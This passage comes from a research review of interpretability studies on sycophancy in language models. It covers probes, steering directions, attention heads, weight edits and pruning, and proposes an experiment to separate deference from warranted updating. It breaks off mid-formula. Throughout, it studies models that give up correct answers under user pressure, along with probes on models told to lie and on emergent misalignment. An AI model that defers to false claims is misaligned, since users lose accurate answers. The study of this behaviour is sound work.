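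The poor transfer to sycophancy seems to arise partly in post-training. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But the evidence is correlational, and the shift could equally be a by-product of training that made the models more sycophantic for other reasons.

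Pandey's probes often transferred much better between sycophancy and factual judgment than Ying and colleagues' probes did, but they classified the user's claim, using activations at the end of the prompt. Ying and colleagues classified the model's answer as switched or kept, using activations averaged over the tokens of its reply. Both results would hold if a model represented a claim as false while processing the prompt but no longer did so while answering.

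### Three readings of a flipped probe

When a frozen probe starts to score a user's false claim as true, there are at least three possible explanations. The table gives an observation that would favor each one.

| Reading | What would favor it | In the Sydney case |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed its mind | Other facts that depend on the claim change too | The model also represents Australia's parliament as meeting in Sydney |
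| The model represents what is true within the conversation or role | The original answer returns when someone asks outside the role | When the user asks for a fact-check of the conversation, Canberra scores as true again |
| The probe lost its meaning | A probe retrained in the new context recovers the original truth | A probe trained on other facts, after similar claims, scores Sydney as false |

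Asking the model again in a fresh chat can't show whether it changed its mind or was playing a role. The weights stay the same, so in either case the model will return to the answer it gives without the user's claim. Researchers have to ask the question while the claim is still in context.

Lampinen and colleagues tested questions about the topic of the conversation and questions unrelated to it, but not facts that would follow from the false claims. Schouten and colleagues came closer to testing such facts by directly changing the representation of a premise. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they moved true-looking premises towards the false end of a truth direction. The probability of hypotheses that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of hypotheses that contradicted them rose. Changing how true one statement looks can therefore change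 how true others look. However, nobody in that experiment had made a false claim, so it doesn't establish that a user's remark would have the same effect.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested for dependent beliefs in models playing historical figures such as Darwin. It scaled probe scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. In Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuning the model to play a character raised the score of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The model maintained those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged, and reasoned consistently from them in 35% of follow-up questions.

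They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, changes a model's behavior broadly. After this training, the probe's score for falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators rose by 0.28. Across all the categories tested, the model defended 56% of its false claims when challenged and used 82% of them in follow-up reasoning. This is closer to what a change of mind should look like, because all three measures moved together. Both methods change the model's weights, which a user's remark can't do. When they only prompted the model to play a character, the character's false beliefs still scored close to other falsehoods on the same topics.

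Lampinen and colleagues favor the explanation that the model is playing a role. In their scripted debate, the representations followed whichever side the model was arguing. They also added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its responses, and the scripted reply criticizes them. The scores then moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not fully recover. In another test, the model's side of the script contained a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, and the representation of related facts hardly changed. Reading or writing false content seems to change the representations less than speaking as someone who believes it.

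The late correction doesn't rule out a change of mind, because a model persuaded by one set of assertions might be persuaded back by another. A better test would ask for the facts without hinting that anything earlier was wrong. The private-grader experiment by Shapira and colleagues changed who would read the answer, but it measured only what the model said.

It is unclear why a few turns of conversation reversed the probe's output in Gemma when a detailed character prompt barely changed it in Llama. The models and topics differ, and a character prompt doesn't contain several turns of the model's own false assertions.

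A truth probe's output can reverse without any persuasion or role play. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple positive statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, systematically labeling true statements as false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The probes had learned something that depended on the wording, and nothing had changed the model's beliefs about the facts.

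Instructions to lie can have a similar effect. According to Ying and colleagues' summary of *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), probes tracked the answer a model had been told to give, not the true one. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that when a truth probe fails, the correct answer can remain linearly recoverable in another direction. A new probe trained on a mixture of contexts recovered it with an AUROC of 1.0 in the final layer of the main model tested.

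The probe must be trained on a mixture of contexts. If the model gives the answer it is supposed to give in every training example, truth and the prescribed answer can't be told apart, and the probe may learn either one. Testing it on more examples of the same kind would not reveal which one it learned. For deference, the training data would need to include cases where the user is right, where the user is wrong, and where the model resists.

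Lampinen and colleagues partly guarded against a broken probe by training it on opposite-day examples and checking that general facts kept their order. They did not retrain a probe inside the long conversations, so the probe's direction could have still represented truth for general facts but no longer for the topic under discussion.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested how direct pushback from a user affects a frozen probe trained to separate correct from incorrect first answers to trivia questions. On held-out questions, the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.85 before the user replied and 0.65 after the user pushed a false answer. The probe's score for the wrong answer also rose by about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the user merely asked again and the model stayed wrong. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise of 0.20, but the pattern did not hold in the other four models tested this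 way. In Qwen, at least, a frozen probe can score a wrong answer as more true even when the user has offered no claim for the model to believe.

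## Separating sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement and warranted updating

Researchers can use truth probes to look for deference indirectly, by checking how a model represents the claim it repeats. They can also train a probe on agreement itself, using examples of agreement with true claims and with false ones. The most detailed study of this kind is by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who also devised the strict filter for neutral answers. They found that a model's representations of the two kinds of agreement are similar in its early layers but clearly different in its middle layers.

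### The agreement grid

Vennemeyer and colleagues label an exchange by comparing the correct answer, the answer the user claims and the answer in the reply.

| | Reply is correct | Reply is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reply matches the user's claim | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Reply differs from the user's claim | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

A reply of 5 is sycophantic agreement if the user has said that 18 − 12 is 5, and incorrect disagreement if the user has correctly said 6. The data are 8,000 arithmetic items and eight factual datasets of about 4,000 items each, on subjects such as which country a city is in and what a Spanish word means. Some replies also flatter the user, which let the researchers study praise separately. In those cases the user may be introduced as a mathematics professor at Caltech, so that calling them brilliant for a simple subtraction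 is excessive.

The direction for each behavior is a difference in means, computed from activations at the token that marks the end of the reply. In Qwen3-30B, these directions separated the two kinds of agreement only moderately in layers 5 to 15, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8, but the AUROC was above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. In early layers, the classifier hardly ever labeled either kind of agreement as disagreement, but it labeled 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine. That share fell to about 7% in late layers.

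Vennemeyer and colleagues took the main direction for each behavior across all nine datasets and measured the cosine similarity between these directions. For sycophantic and genuine agreement, it was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 35. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

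They then steered the models along each direction. Without steering, Qwen3-30B almost never deferred on the filtered questions and always agreed when the user was right, so steering could only raise sycophantic agreement and lower genuine agreement. Steering along each direction strongly changed the corresponding behavior and barely changed the others. Averaged over layers, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed it 23 times as much as the next most affected behavior in Qwen3-30B, and 7 times as much in Llama-3.1-8B. These averages can overstate how selective the steering is, because a layer with a tiny side effect contributes a very large ratio.

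The effects were much smaller on unfiltered questions about popular misconceptions, where Qwen agreed with misinformation about half the time. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Vennemeyer and colleagues report a selectivity of about 26 for this direction. But genuine agreement made up only about 6% of the replies, so it had little room to fall. Sycophantic agreement fell by 9% of its starting level and genuine agreement by 3%, a ratio of about 3.

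### Two ordinary signals would give the same results

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model encodes sycophantic and genuine agreement separately. But a model with no signal specific to sycophancy would produce nearly all of the same measurements if it separately represented whether a reply agrees with the user and whether the reply is false.

Suppose the first entry of an imaginary activation is 1 when the reply agrees with the user, and the second is f when the reply is false. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, f), genuine agreement (1, 0), correct disagreement (0, 0) and incorrect disagreement (0, f). With equal numbers of each, subtracting the average of the other three cells gives

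sycophantic direction = ⅔ (1, f)

genuine direction = ⅔ (1, −f)

cosine = (1 − f²) / (1 + f²)

Before the model has computed whether the reply is true, f should be close to zero, and the cosine is then close to 1. The cosine falls to 0.6 at f = 0.5 and to zero at f = 1. A growing falsehood signal would therefore produce the measured fall from 0.99 to 0.07. At f = 1, the sycophantic direction also ranks sycophantic agreement above all other cells, with an AUROC of 1.0.

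The same two entries can explain the selective steering, if pushing along each has the expected effect. Adding the sycophantic direction would then push the model both to agree and to give a false answer. Both pushes favor the user's claim when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

The researchers also removed the directions for one behavior from the activations and tried to detect each behavior again. Only the removed behavior became undetectable in later layers. But the imaginary model would give the same result, because removing a direction always eliminates the score along it, and the other behaviors would stay detectable because that model's directions are at right angles to each other.

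The separation is still real, but the probe seems to detect agreement with claims that contradict the model's stored knowledge, which is not quite the same as deference. It would probably also flag a model that follows a misprint in a normally reliable textbook, since the misprint contradicts the model's stored knowledge too.

### Whose replies the probe was reading

If Qwen almost never deferred on the filtered questions, its own answers can't have supplied thousands of examples of sycophantic agreement. The researchers instead wrote the replies from templates, such as "I think 18-12=5", and recorded the model's activations after it had read them. The probe therefore learned from the model's processing of false replies that it had not generated.

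In Llama-3.3-70B, the signal's average AUROC over an arithmetic and a factual dataset was 0.98 at the end-of-reply marker and at the token before it, but only 0.62 one token earlier. The replies were short, so that earlier token is probably the answer itself. The signal may be an assessment of the finished sentence, which would come too late to have influenced the answer.

The experiment is good evidence that models register a false reply once it is complete. It is much weaker evidence about whether they register the error while deciding to agree, which the registered-but-overridden account requires. Steering partly fills the gap, since adding the direction made the model produce sycophantic answers of its own. But this doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it defers without steering.

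### Replies the model wrote itself

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares factual sycophancy with opinion sycophancy, in which a model moves from a neutral position to endorsing the user's view. GPT-5-mini wrote an opening exchange in which a user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, and the assistant corrected the claim or stayed neutral. The user then pushed back with one of ten stock phrases, and Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the next reply, which could give in or hold the original position. GPT-5 judged whether that reply was sycophantic, and a human annotator agreed with its judgments on 88% of a sample.

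Baez and colleagues borrowed a test from cognitive science, where two abilities count as separate if damage can impair either one without affecting the other. They trained a probe on each kind of sycophancy and tested each probe on both kinds.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, Gemma-3-12B | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
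| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering results were similar. The cosine between the two steering directions was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, applying the two directions separately lowered opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. The difference was smaller for factual sycophancy, which fell to 9% with separate directions and 11% with the combined one. A behavior that corresponds to one direction in one model may therefore correspond to two in another.

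Gemma's factual probe transferred to opinions, which have no correct answer to contradict, so it can't depend on falsehood alone. It may depend on the wording of a concession. The researchers recorded activations at the end of the reply, after trimming it to the part that best showed whether the model had given in, and a phrase like "you're right" could appear there in both factual and opinion cases. Llama's poor transfer is harder to interpret. Its factual probe may have relied on falsehood, or the two datasets may differ in some accidental way, which Baez and colleagues acknowledge is likely to some extent.

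The model had not written the correction it later abandoned, and the study did not filter out facts the model didn't know. Some of what the study counted as factual sycophancy could therefore be ignorance. The study also compared giving in with holding firm, so a probe could succeed by detecting any change of position, including a justified one.

### Separating the user's belief from the answer

Comparing supplied replies can also confuse agreement with falsehood. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and says "I believe it is Sydney", and a researcher subtracts the activations for the reply "Canberra" from those for the reply "Sydney". The result mixes agreement with the user, falsehood, and whatever distinguishes the two cities. Averaging over many questions removes the differences between particular answers, but if the user is always wrong, agreement and falsehood remain mixed.

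Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, avoid this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the prompt. Each question comes with and without the user's belief, and with an answer that agrees with the belief or opposes it. Their direction is

d = (1/N) Σ (h with belief − h without belief)

where both activations in a pair come from the same question with the same supplied answer. In the example, they would compare "Sydney" after the user has mentioned Sydney with "Sydney" after a neutral question. Only the stated belief differs.

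They measured behavior separately, with the answer left open. The belief push is how far, in logits, the user's belief shifts the model's preference toward the user's option over the alternative. If a model prefers Canberra by 2 without the user's belief and Sydney by 1 with it, the belief push is 3. Most of the push arose in the middle to late layers of three mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many specialized sub-networks.

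Subtracting the direction in proportion to how strongly it was present removed 77% of the belief push in OLMoE, 87% in Qwen1.5-MoE and 60% in Granite. Subtracting a fixed amount removed only 31% to 42% of the push and did more damage to arithmetic reasoning. The largest side effect of the proportional method was a fall in Granite's score on the TruthfulQA benchmark to 66% of its original level. Instructing the models to be objective increased the push in all three.

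This contrast isolates the user's statement more cleanly than a comparison of forced answers. But the resulting direction marks that the user stated a belief, not that the model followed it. A model that reads "I believe it is Sydney" and answers Canberra should still show a strong signal along it. The belief push also counts any shift towards the user's view, justified or not, so removing it entirely would block a user's good corrections along with the bad ones.

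### Five cases

A question about the capital of Australia can illustrate all the cases a probe for deference has to handle. In four of them, the model's neutral answer is Canberra. In the case where the user is right to correct the model, the model has learned the wrong answer, so its neutral answer is Sydney.

| Case | What happens | Conflict | Answer changes | Good support | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
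| Genuine agreement | User says Canberra, model agrees | No | No | Not needed | True |
| Deference | User says "I believe it is Sydney", model switches | Yes | Yes | No | False |
| Misled update | A normally reliable encyclopedia has Sydney by mistake, model follows it | Yes | Yes | Yes | False |
| Sound correction | A reliable encyclopedia has Canberra, model abandons Sydney | Yes | Yes | Yes | True |
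| Resistance | User says "I believe it is Sydney", model keeps Canberra | Yes | No | No | True |

Most published work compares deference with genuine agreement, as Vennemeyer and colleagues do, or with resistance, as Baez and colleagues do. A probe can separate deference from genuine agreement by detecting a conflict or a false reply, and from resistance by detecting a changed answer. Misled updates and sound corrections also involve both a conflict and a changed answer. They differ from deference only in the support for the new answer, so comparing deference with them is the comparison that bears on whether deference has an internal signature.

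The misled update is a stricter control than the sound correction because it can use the same question, neutral answer and false claim as deference, with only the source changed. A sound correction requires a question the model gets wrong, and such questions may differ in difficulty or familiarity. The model's stored answer to them is also false, so a probe for contradiction with stored knowledge would flag the correction just as it flags deference.

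No published study appears to have trained a probe to separate deference from these two kinds of warranted update. In the closest study, Ma and colleagues computed one direction for yielding to pressure and another for updating on evidence. The average cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all 16 combinations of model and dataset, and many of the same neurons and attention heads contributed to both behaviors.

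Part of that similarity may arise because each direction is the average activation after a follow-up message minus the average without one, so both directions include the effect of receiving any follow-up message. If this shared effect were as large as the effect specific to each kind of message, and the specific effects were unrelated, the cosine would be 0.5. The pressure and evidence conditions also used different questions and wording, and the study contains no misled updates.

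### An experiment that could separate them

A suitable experiment would start from questions that the model answers consistently when asked neutrally, including some that it consistently gets wrong. For each question, it would present the same alternative answer with weak support and with strong support. It would keep the cases in which the model switches to the alternative, along with cases in which it doesn't.

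An update is warranted only if the support for the new answer is strong enough to outweigh the model's confidence in its original one. For example, if a model gives Canberra 95% on a four-option question and divides the rest evenly, the odds of Canberra over Sydney are 57 to 1. A source supporting Sydney that is right 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, improves Sydney's odds by a factor of 27, so the model should still answer Canberra. Two such sources, if independent, improve them by a factor of 729, and the model should then prefer Sydney by about 13 to 1. An update treated as warranted because a single textbook supports it would therefore often be unwarranted.

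The prompts should differ in wording as little as possible. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) presents the same wrong answer in five framings, from a bare "The answer is" to a claim of expertise or of general agreement. The sentences that Shapira and colleagues used to vary the speaker would also work. Those that state a source's accuracy are especially useful, since changing only "90% of the time" to "25% of the time" turns good support on a four-option question into a guess. Each kind of source should also be reliable in some prompts and unreliable in others, so that some cite a textbook known for its misprints and others a careful friend. Otherwise a probe could succeed by recognizing the word "textbook".

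*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) offers a template for the controls. It varies evidence and pressure independently around one fixed proposition, such as whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The control for evidence is a cue that points the same way but adds no relevant fact, and the control for pressure keeps the same stakeholder but removes the preference. The study measures only behavior, so a search for internal signatures would also need to record activations in a design like this.

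The model should reply with only an option letter, so that deferring and warranted replies are identical. The probe should read the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Sampling several replies to one prompt won't provide both switched and unswitched cases for this probe, because the activations at that token are the same every time. The unswitched cases have to come from paraphrases or other questions on which the model is about equally confident.

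The unswitched cases are necessary because a probe trained only on deference and warranted updates could simply read how reliable the source is. That information is in the prompt whatever the model does with it. If s is the average probe score in each condition, the quantity to compute is

D = [s(weak, switched) − s(weak, kept)] − [s(strong, switched) − s(strong, kept)]

where "weak" and "strong" describe the support, and "kept" means that the model kept its neutral answer. The table gives the scores for four imaginary probes.

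| What the probe detects | Weak, switched | Weak, kept | Strong, switched | Strong, kept | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak source | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coming change of answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The sum of those two | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Following weak support | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that adds two ordinary signals, neither specific to deference, still ranks deference above every other case and gets a perfect AUROC. The agreement grid has the same ambiguity, since agreement and falsehood could add up to an apparent signal for sycophancy. D removes this ambiguity by measuring whether switching raises the score more when support is weak.

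### How to read the possible results

If D were clearly positive for sources and kinds of pressure absent from the training data, the model would have an internal signal that arises specifically when it follows weak support. This would be the best evidence so far that deference differs internally from other updating, and it would justify testing whether changing the signal changes the behavior.

A high AUROC with D near zero would mean that the model represents both weak support and the coming change of answer, but that the probe found no further signal linking them. This would fit Shapira and colleagues' account of deference as a form of ordinary updating, which their weight-pruning experiments also support. A monitor could still be useful by raising an alarm whenever both signals were present, though it would be detecting the circumstances of deference rather than a dedicated mechanism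 for it.

The probe might also succeed only on the sources and phrasings it was trained on. Shapira and colleagues trained a sycophancy probe on supplied answers to prompts in which a user suggested a wrong option. Its AUROC was 1.00 on rewordings of the same suggestion, but fell to between 0.75 and 0.82 when users argued for their choice or pushed back after the model had answered. In those cases, the probe was right only about half the time at its original threshold. They do not report testing it on claims from reliable sources. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that different kinds of social pressure, such as flattery and group agreement, shift activations along different directions, so holding out whole kinds of pressure from training is a much harder test than holding out questions.

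The least informative result would be that the probe cannot separate the cases at all. If the model follows strong sources more often than weak ones, it must process the difference somewhere, and the probe may have been applied to the wrong layer or token. If the model treats all sources alike, there may be no difference to find. The models tested by Wang and colleagues, for example, treated beginners and experts almost alike. The experiment should therefore use a model whose answers have been shown to depend on the source.

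## Intervening to see whether deference has its own mechanism

A probe that passed this test would show only that a model's activations differ when it follows a weakly supported claim. To find out what produces deference, researchers have to change something inside the model and see which behaviors change. If deference has its own mechanism, damaging it should make the model defer less but still accept good corrections as often as before.

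### Why a readable signal may do nothing

Suppose two entries in the residual stream both rise when a model is about to defer, but later layers use only one of them. A probe that relies on the other entry would detect deference well, but changing that entry would not affect the reply.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into features. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and separately by how much a small change in each shifts the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 of the top 200 features appeared in both rankings. Deleting features that ranked highly in both flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on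 how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. When they repeated the test on new samples, the first two rates were closer, at 10.5% and 5.9%.

The flips did not make the model more honest. In one set of 90 flips, 86 changed the answer from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct. An intervention that reduces agreement with false claims could likewise just make a model answer "no" more often.

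Probe directions can be poor steering directions for the same reason. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions in three model families and found that the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best one for changing it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. The probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and they became much better for steering. So a component may still matter even if steering along its probe's direction fails, because the probe may have picked up a part of the component's activity that the rest of the model doesn't use.

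### Attention heads and the user's doubt

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared three places to intervene: the residual stream, the feed-forward (MLP) layers and individual attention heads. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions about common misconceptions, then expressed doubt about each answer without offering another. Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%.

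Probes could distinguish giving in from holding firm almost everywhere in the model. In Gemma, they reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the MLP layers, but only a few attention heads, all in the middle layers, were highly informative. The training examples may have made the probes' task too easy. They differed only in the model's second reply, and when the model gave in, that reply often included an apology. A probe could recognize the apology without detecting anything about the decision to defer.

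Steering showed much clearer differences between the components. Steering the best attention heads away from the probe's direction reduced Llama's rate of abandoned answers from 51.7% to 25.0%. Steering its MLP layers or residual stream reduced the rate only to about 44%, no better than steering in random directions. Steering several MLP layers at once often made the text incoherent. In Gemma, steering the heads reduced the rate from 40.7% to 34.4%, and the other two interventions did not reduce it.

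The result for Gemma is weaker than it looks. The reported accuracies fit a test set of 164 questions. If so, the number of abandoned answers fell only from about 35 to 31. Gemma's accuracy after the challenge rose by 11 percentage points, but more than half of that gain came from correcting wrong first answers. The intervention seems to have improved Gemma's second answers in general at least as much as it stopped the model from giving in. In Llama, nearly all the improvement came from keeping correct answers.

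Genadi and colleagues also found that, while Gemma writes its second answer, the most informative heads attend mainly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, whereas the least informative heads spread their attention over the whole dialogue. The most informative heads may be one route by which the doubt affects the reply. However, Genadi and colleagues selected heads by how well they distinguish replies that give in from replies that don't, which favors heads that attend to apologies.

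They then compared their direction with the truthful direction from *Inference-Time Intervention*, an earlier study that steered attention heads to make answers more accurate. About a third of the top 32 heads were the same, and the average cosine between the two directions was −0.22. Steering along the truthful direction made Gemma's first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it gave in. Knowing the answer and keeping it under pressure therefore seem to depend on partly different processes. Pandey found more overlap between deference and factual judgment, but in those prompts the user named an answer the model could check. A user who only expresses doubt gives the model much less to evaluate.

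### A single weight matrix

Noël (2026), in *Belief Without Justification*, traces sycophancy to a different kind of component. In ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, a single weight matrix in one MLP layer had a large effect on it. The method relies on singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that amount by σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The parts are ordered by σ, starting with the largest, σ₁. If σ₁ is 10 and σ₂ is 1, an input with 0.5 along v₁ and 1 along v₂ produces 5 along u₁ and 1 along u₂. Halving σ₁ reduces the 5 to 2.5 and changes nothing else.

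Noël found that shrinking the dominant part of the chosen matrix reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, while enlarging it raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs. The edit failed only on Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the behavior was spread across many parts of the matrix. Noël had predicted this from the weights alone. A companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, uses the same kind of measurement to choose which layer to edit, without using examples of sycophancy. It also reports that strong compression damages other capabilities, although in Gemma-4-E2B a suitable edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

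Noël's result seems to conflict with that of Genadi and colleagues, who found that steering MLP layers had little effect. But they steered along probe directions, which can miss what a layer contributes, whereas Noël changed the layer's weights. The two also studied different models and different kinds of pressure. MLP layers also seemed important in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), which used a probe to select about 3% of the MLP neurons in two Gemma-2 models and trained only those neurons to reduce sycophancy.

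Attention heads and MLP layers can also be successive steps in one process. The heads would carry the user's words to the position where the model answers, and an MLP layer would use them to make agreement more likely. Interrupting either step would reduce deference, so reducing it by intervening on one does not show that the other is irrelevant. Ma and colleagues found components of both kinds by copying activations from runs with user pressure into runs without it. On one dataset, the 5,000 most important components reproduced 63% to 85% of the shift that the pressure had caused, while random components reproduced almost none.

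The largest part of a weight matrix is unlikely to serve only to make the model agree with users. It may pass on any claim in the prompt, or amplify something even more general. To distinguish these possibilities, we need to measure how the edited model treats good corrections, as well as how much its sycophancy falls.

### Pruning the weights behind deference

Shapira and colleagues identified individual weights that support deference in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, set them to zero, and tested whether the models still accepted information from reliable sources.

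They started with multiple-choice questions that both models answered correctly when nobody offered a view. A user then suggested a wrong option or doubted the right one, either in the first message or after the model had answered. For each model, they kept 512 examples in which it gave in. They then scored every eligible weight by the average of

score(w) = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is the loss on the deferring reply, which rises as the reply becomes less likely, and ∂ℓ/∂w is how fast the loss changes as the weight increases. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero. Take a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2. Its score is −0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.1, so removing it should reduce the probability of the deferring reply from, say, 60% to about 54%. A weight of −0.3 with the same gradient scores −0.06, and removing it should make deference slightly more likely.

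Some high-scoring weights may also matter for everything else the model does. To protect these, Shapira and colleagues computed a second score on a preservation set of 512 ordinary instructions and neutral questions. This score averages the size of the predicted change in loss, ignoring its sign. If removing a weight would raise the loss by 0.1 on one example and lower it by 0.1 on another, the signed average would be zero, but the preservation score would be 0.1. They excluded the weights with the highest preservation scores in each matrix, ranked the rest by how much they supported deference, and set the top 1,000 to zero, about one in ten million of the eligible weights.

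On new questions with familiar wording, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. The effect also appeared on a dataset and with kinds of pressure not used in the selection. When users pushed back after an answer, Llama's rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. When they attached a brief argument to the wrong option, it fell from 89.7% to 55.4%. As a control, zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same matrices changed these rates by no more than half a percentage point.

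The pruned models largely kept their general capabilities, with no score on the twelve standard tasks falling by more than four points. Two of those tasks required the models to work out the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, and performance on them hardly changed. The models could still learn from context, so any drop in how readily they update must be more specific than a general loss of that ability.

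### What else the pruning weakened

Such a loss occurred, even though neither the examples of deference nor the preservation set contained claims from reliable sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds in the direction it supported, before and after pruning.

| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 (−35%) | 16.37 → 9.42 (−42%) |
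| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 (−40%) | 24.97 → 15.91 (−36%) |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 (−53%) | 24.86 → 18.72 (−25%) |
| User doubts a right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 (−11%) | 14.05 → 8.53 (−39%) |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 → 1.57 (−15%) | 17.20 → 11.29 (−34%) |

In Llama, the pruning weakened the model's response to good corrections from reliable sources more than its response to users' false claims. In Qwen, it weakened the response to false claims somewhat more, but the model still lost a quarter of its response to good corrections. This is the best evidence so far that deference to users shares a mechanism with in-context updating, because it comes from changing the model and the researchers had not selected the weights for this effect.

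The table also suggests that the shared part may be quite simple. Llama became much less responsive to claims that named an answer, but only slightly less responsive to doubts that named no alternative. Many of the pruned weights may just help the model repeat an answer that appears in the prompt. A useful control would mention an option without endorsing it, for example by saying it is printed in italics. In Qwen, assertions and doubts lost similar amounts of influence, so copying alone can't explain its results.

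Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. If deference and updating rely on the same weights, the new set of 1,000 should contain many of the old ones. The overlap was 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Rerunning the original selection with different examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 84.7% and 69.9%, which are realistic upper limits for this method. Weights selected for recalling trivia overlapped with the sycophancy set by 1% or less.

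The two behaviors therefore share a little under half of the weights that the method can reliably recover. The trivia control could have been more demanding, because it used open questions, while the sycophancy and source prompts were all multiple choice and mentioned a particular option. Still, the control makes it unlikely that the overlap comes only from weights needed to recall facts.

Pruning had no consistent effect on excessive praise of users' work or uncritical support for their personal decisions. The disrupted mechanism seems to deal with claims about answers, not with pleasing the user in general.

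### Blunt remedies

Less invasive methods show a similar trade-off. Shapira and colleagues gave models system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user, and steered the open models away from user suggestions. These methods made the models less likely to adopt answers from users, but also less likely to adopt answers from trustworthy sources. The two reductions were correlated, at 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open ones.

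Comparing the same model with and without a remedy is more informative than comparing different models, which may differ in how confident they are in their original answers. That could be why Claude Opus 5 adopted far fewer suggestions than Claude Sonnet 5 from both users and trustworthy sources.

The correlations could still arise without a shared mechanism. Most of the claims from experts and textbooks appeared in the user's message, so a model told to treat the user's claims skeptically might reasonably doubt those too. Some remedies were also crude. One system prompt reduced Llama's rate of giving in from 57.4% to 21.8%, more than pruning did, but it also reduced Llama's trivia score from 62.4% to 37.2%. Pruning is better evidence of a shared mechanism because it gives the model no instruction to misapply.

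### How shared weights can coexist with separate directions

Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer sycophantic agreement with little effect on genuine agreement, which seems to suggest that deference does have its own mechanism. But the studies compare deference with different behaviors and at different levels of detail.

| Study | Deference compared with | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
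| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Agreeing with a true claim | Directions | Nearly unrelated in some later layers |
| Genadi and colleagues | Answering truthfully | Top 32 heads | 32% shared |
| Pandey | Judging whether a statement is true | Top heads | 40% to 87% shared |
| Ma and colleagues | Updating on evidence | Top 50 neurons and top 50 heads, one dataset | 64% to 90% and 52% to 70% shared |
| Shapira and colleagues | Following a reliable source | 1,000 weights | 30% to 39% shared |

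Only the last two rows bear directly on whether deference is separate from updating, and both show considerable overlap. A model that agrees with a true claim usually has nothing to update, so steering that leaves genuine agreement intact might still make the model reject good corrections. The percentages also aren't comparable, because a model has a few hundred or a few thousand heads but billions of weights, so sharing a third of 1,000 weights is much further above chance than sharing a third of 32 heads. Two behaviors can use the same head but different weights within it.

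A simple calculation shows how the mechanism could be partly shared. Suppose a model moves towards a claimed answer by

shift = g × c

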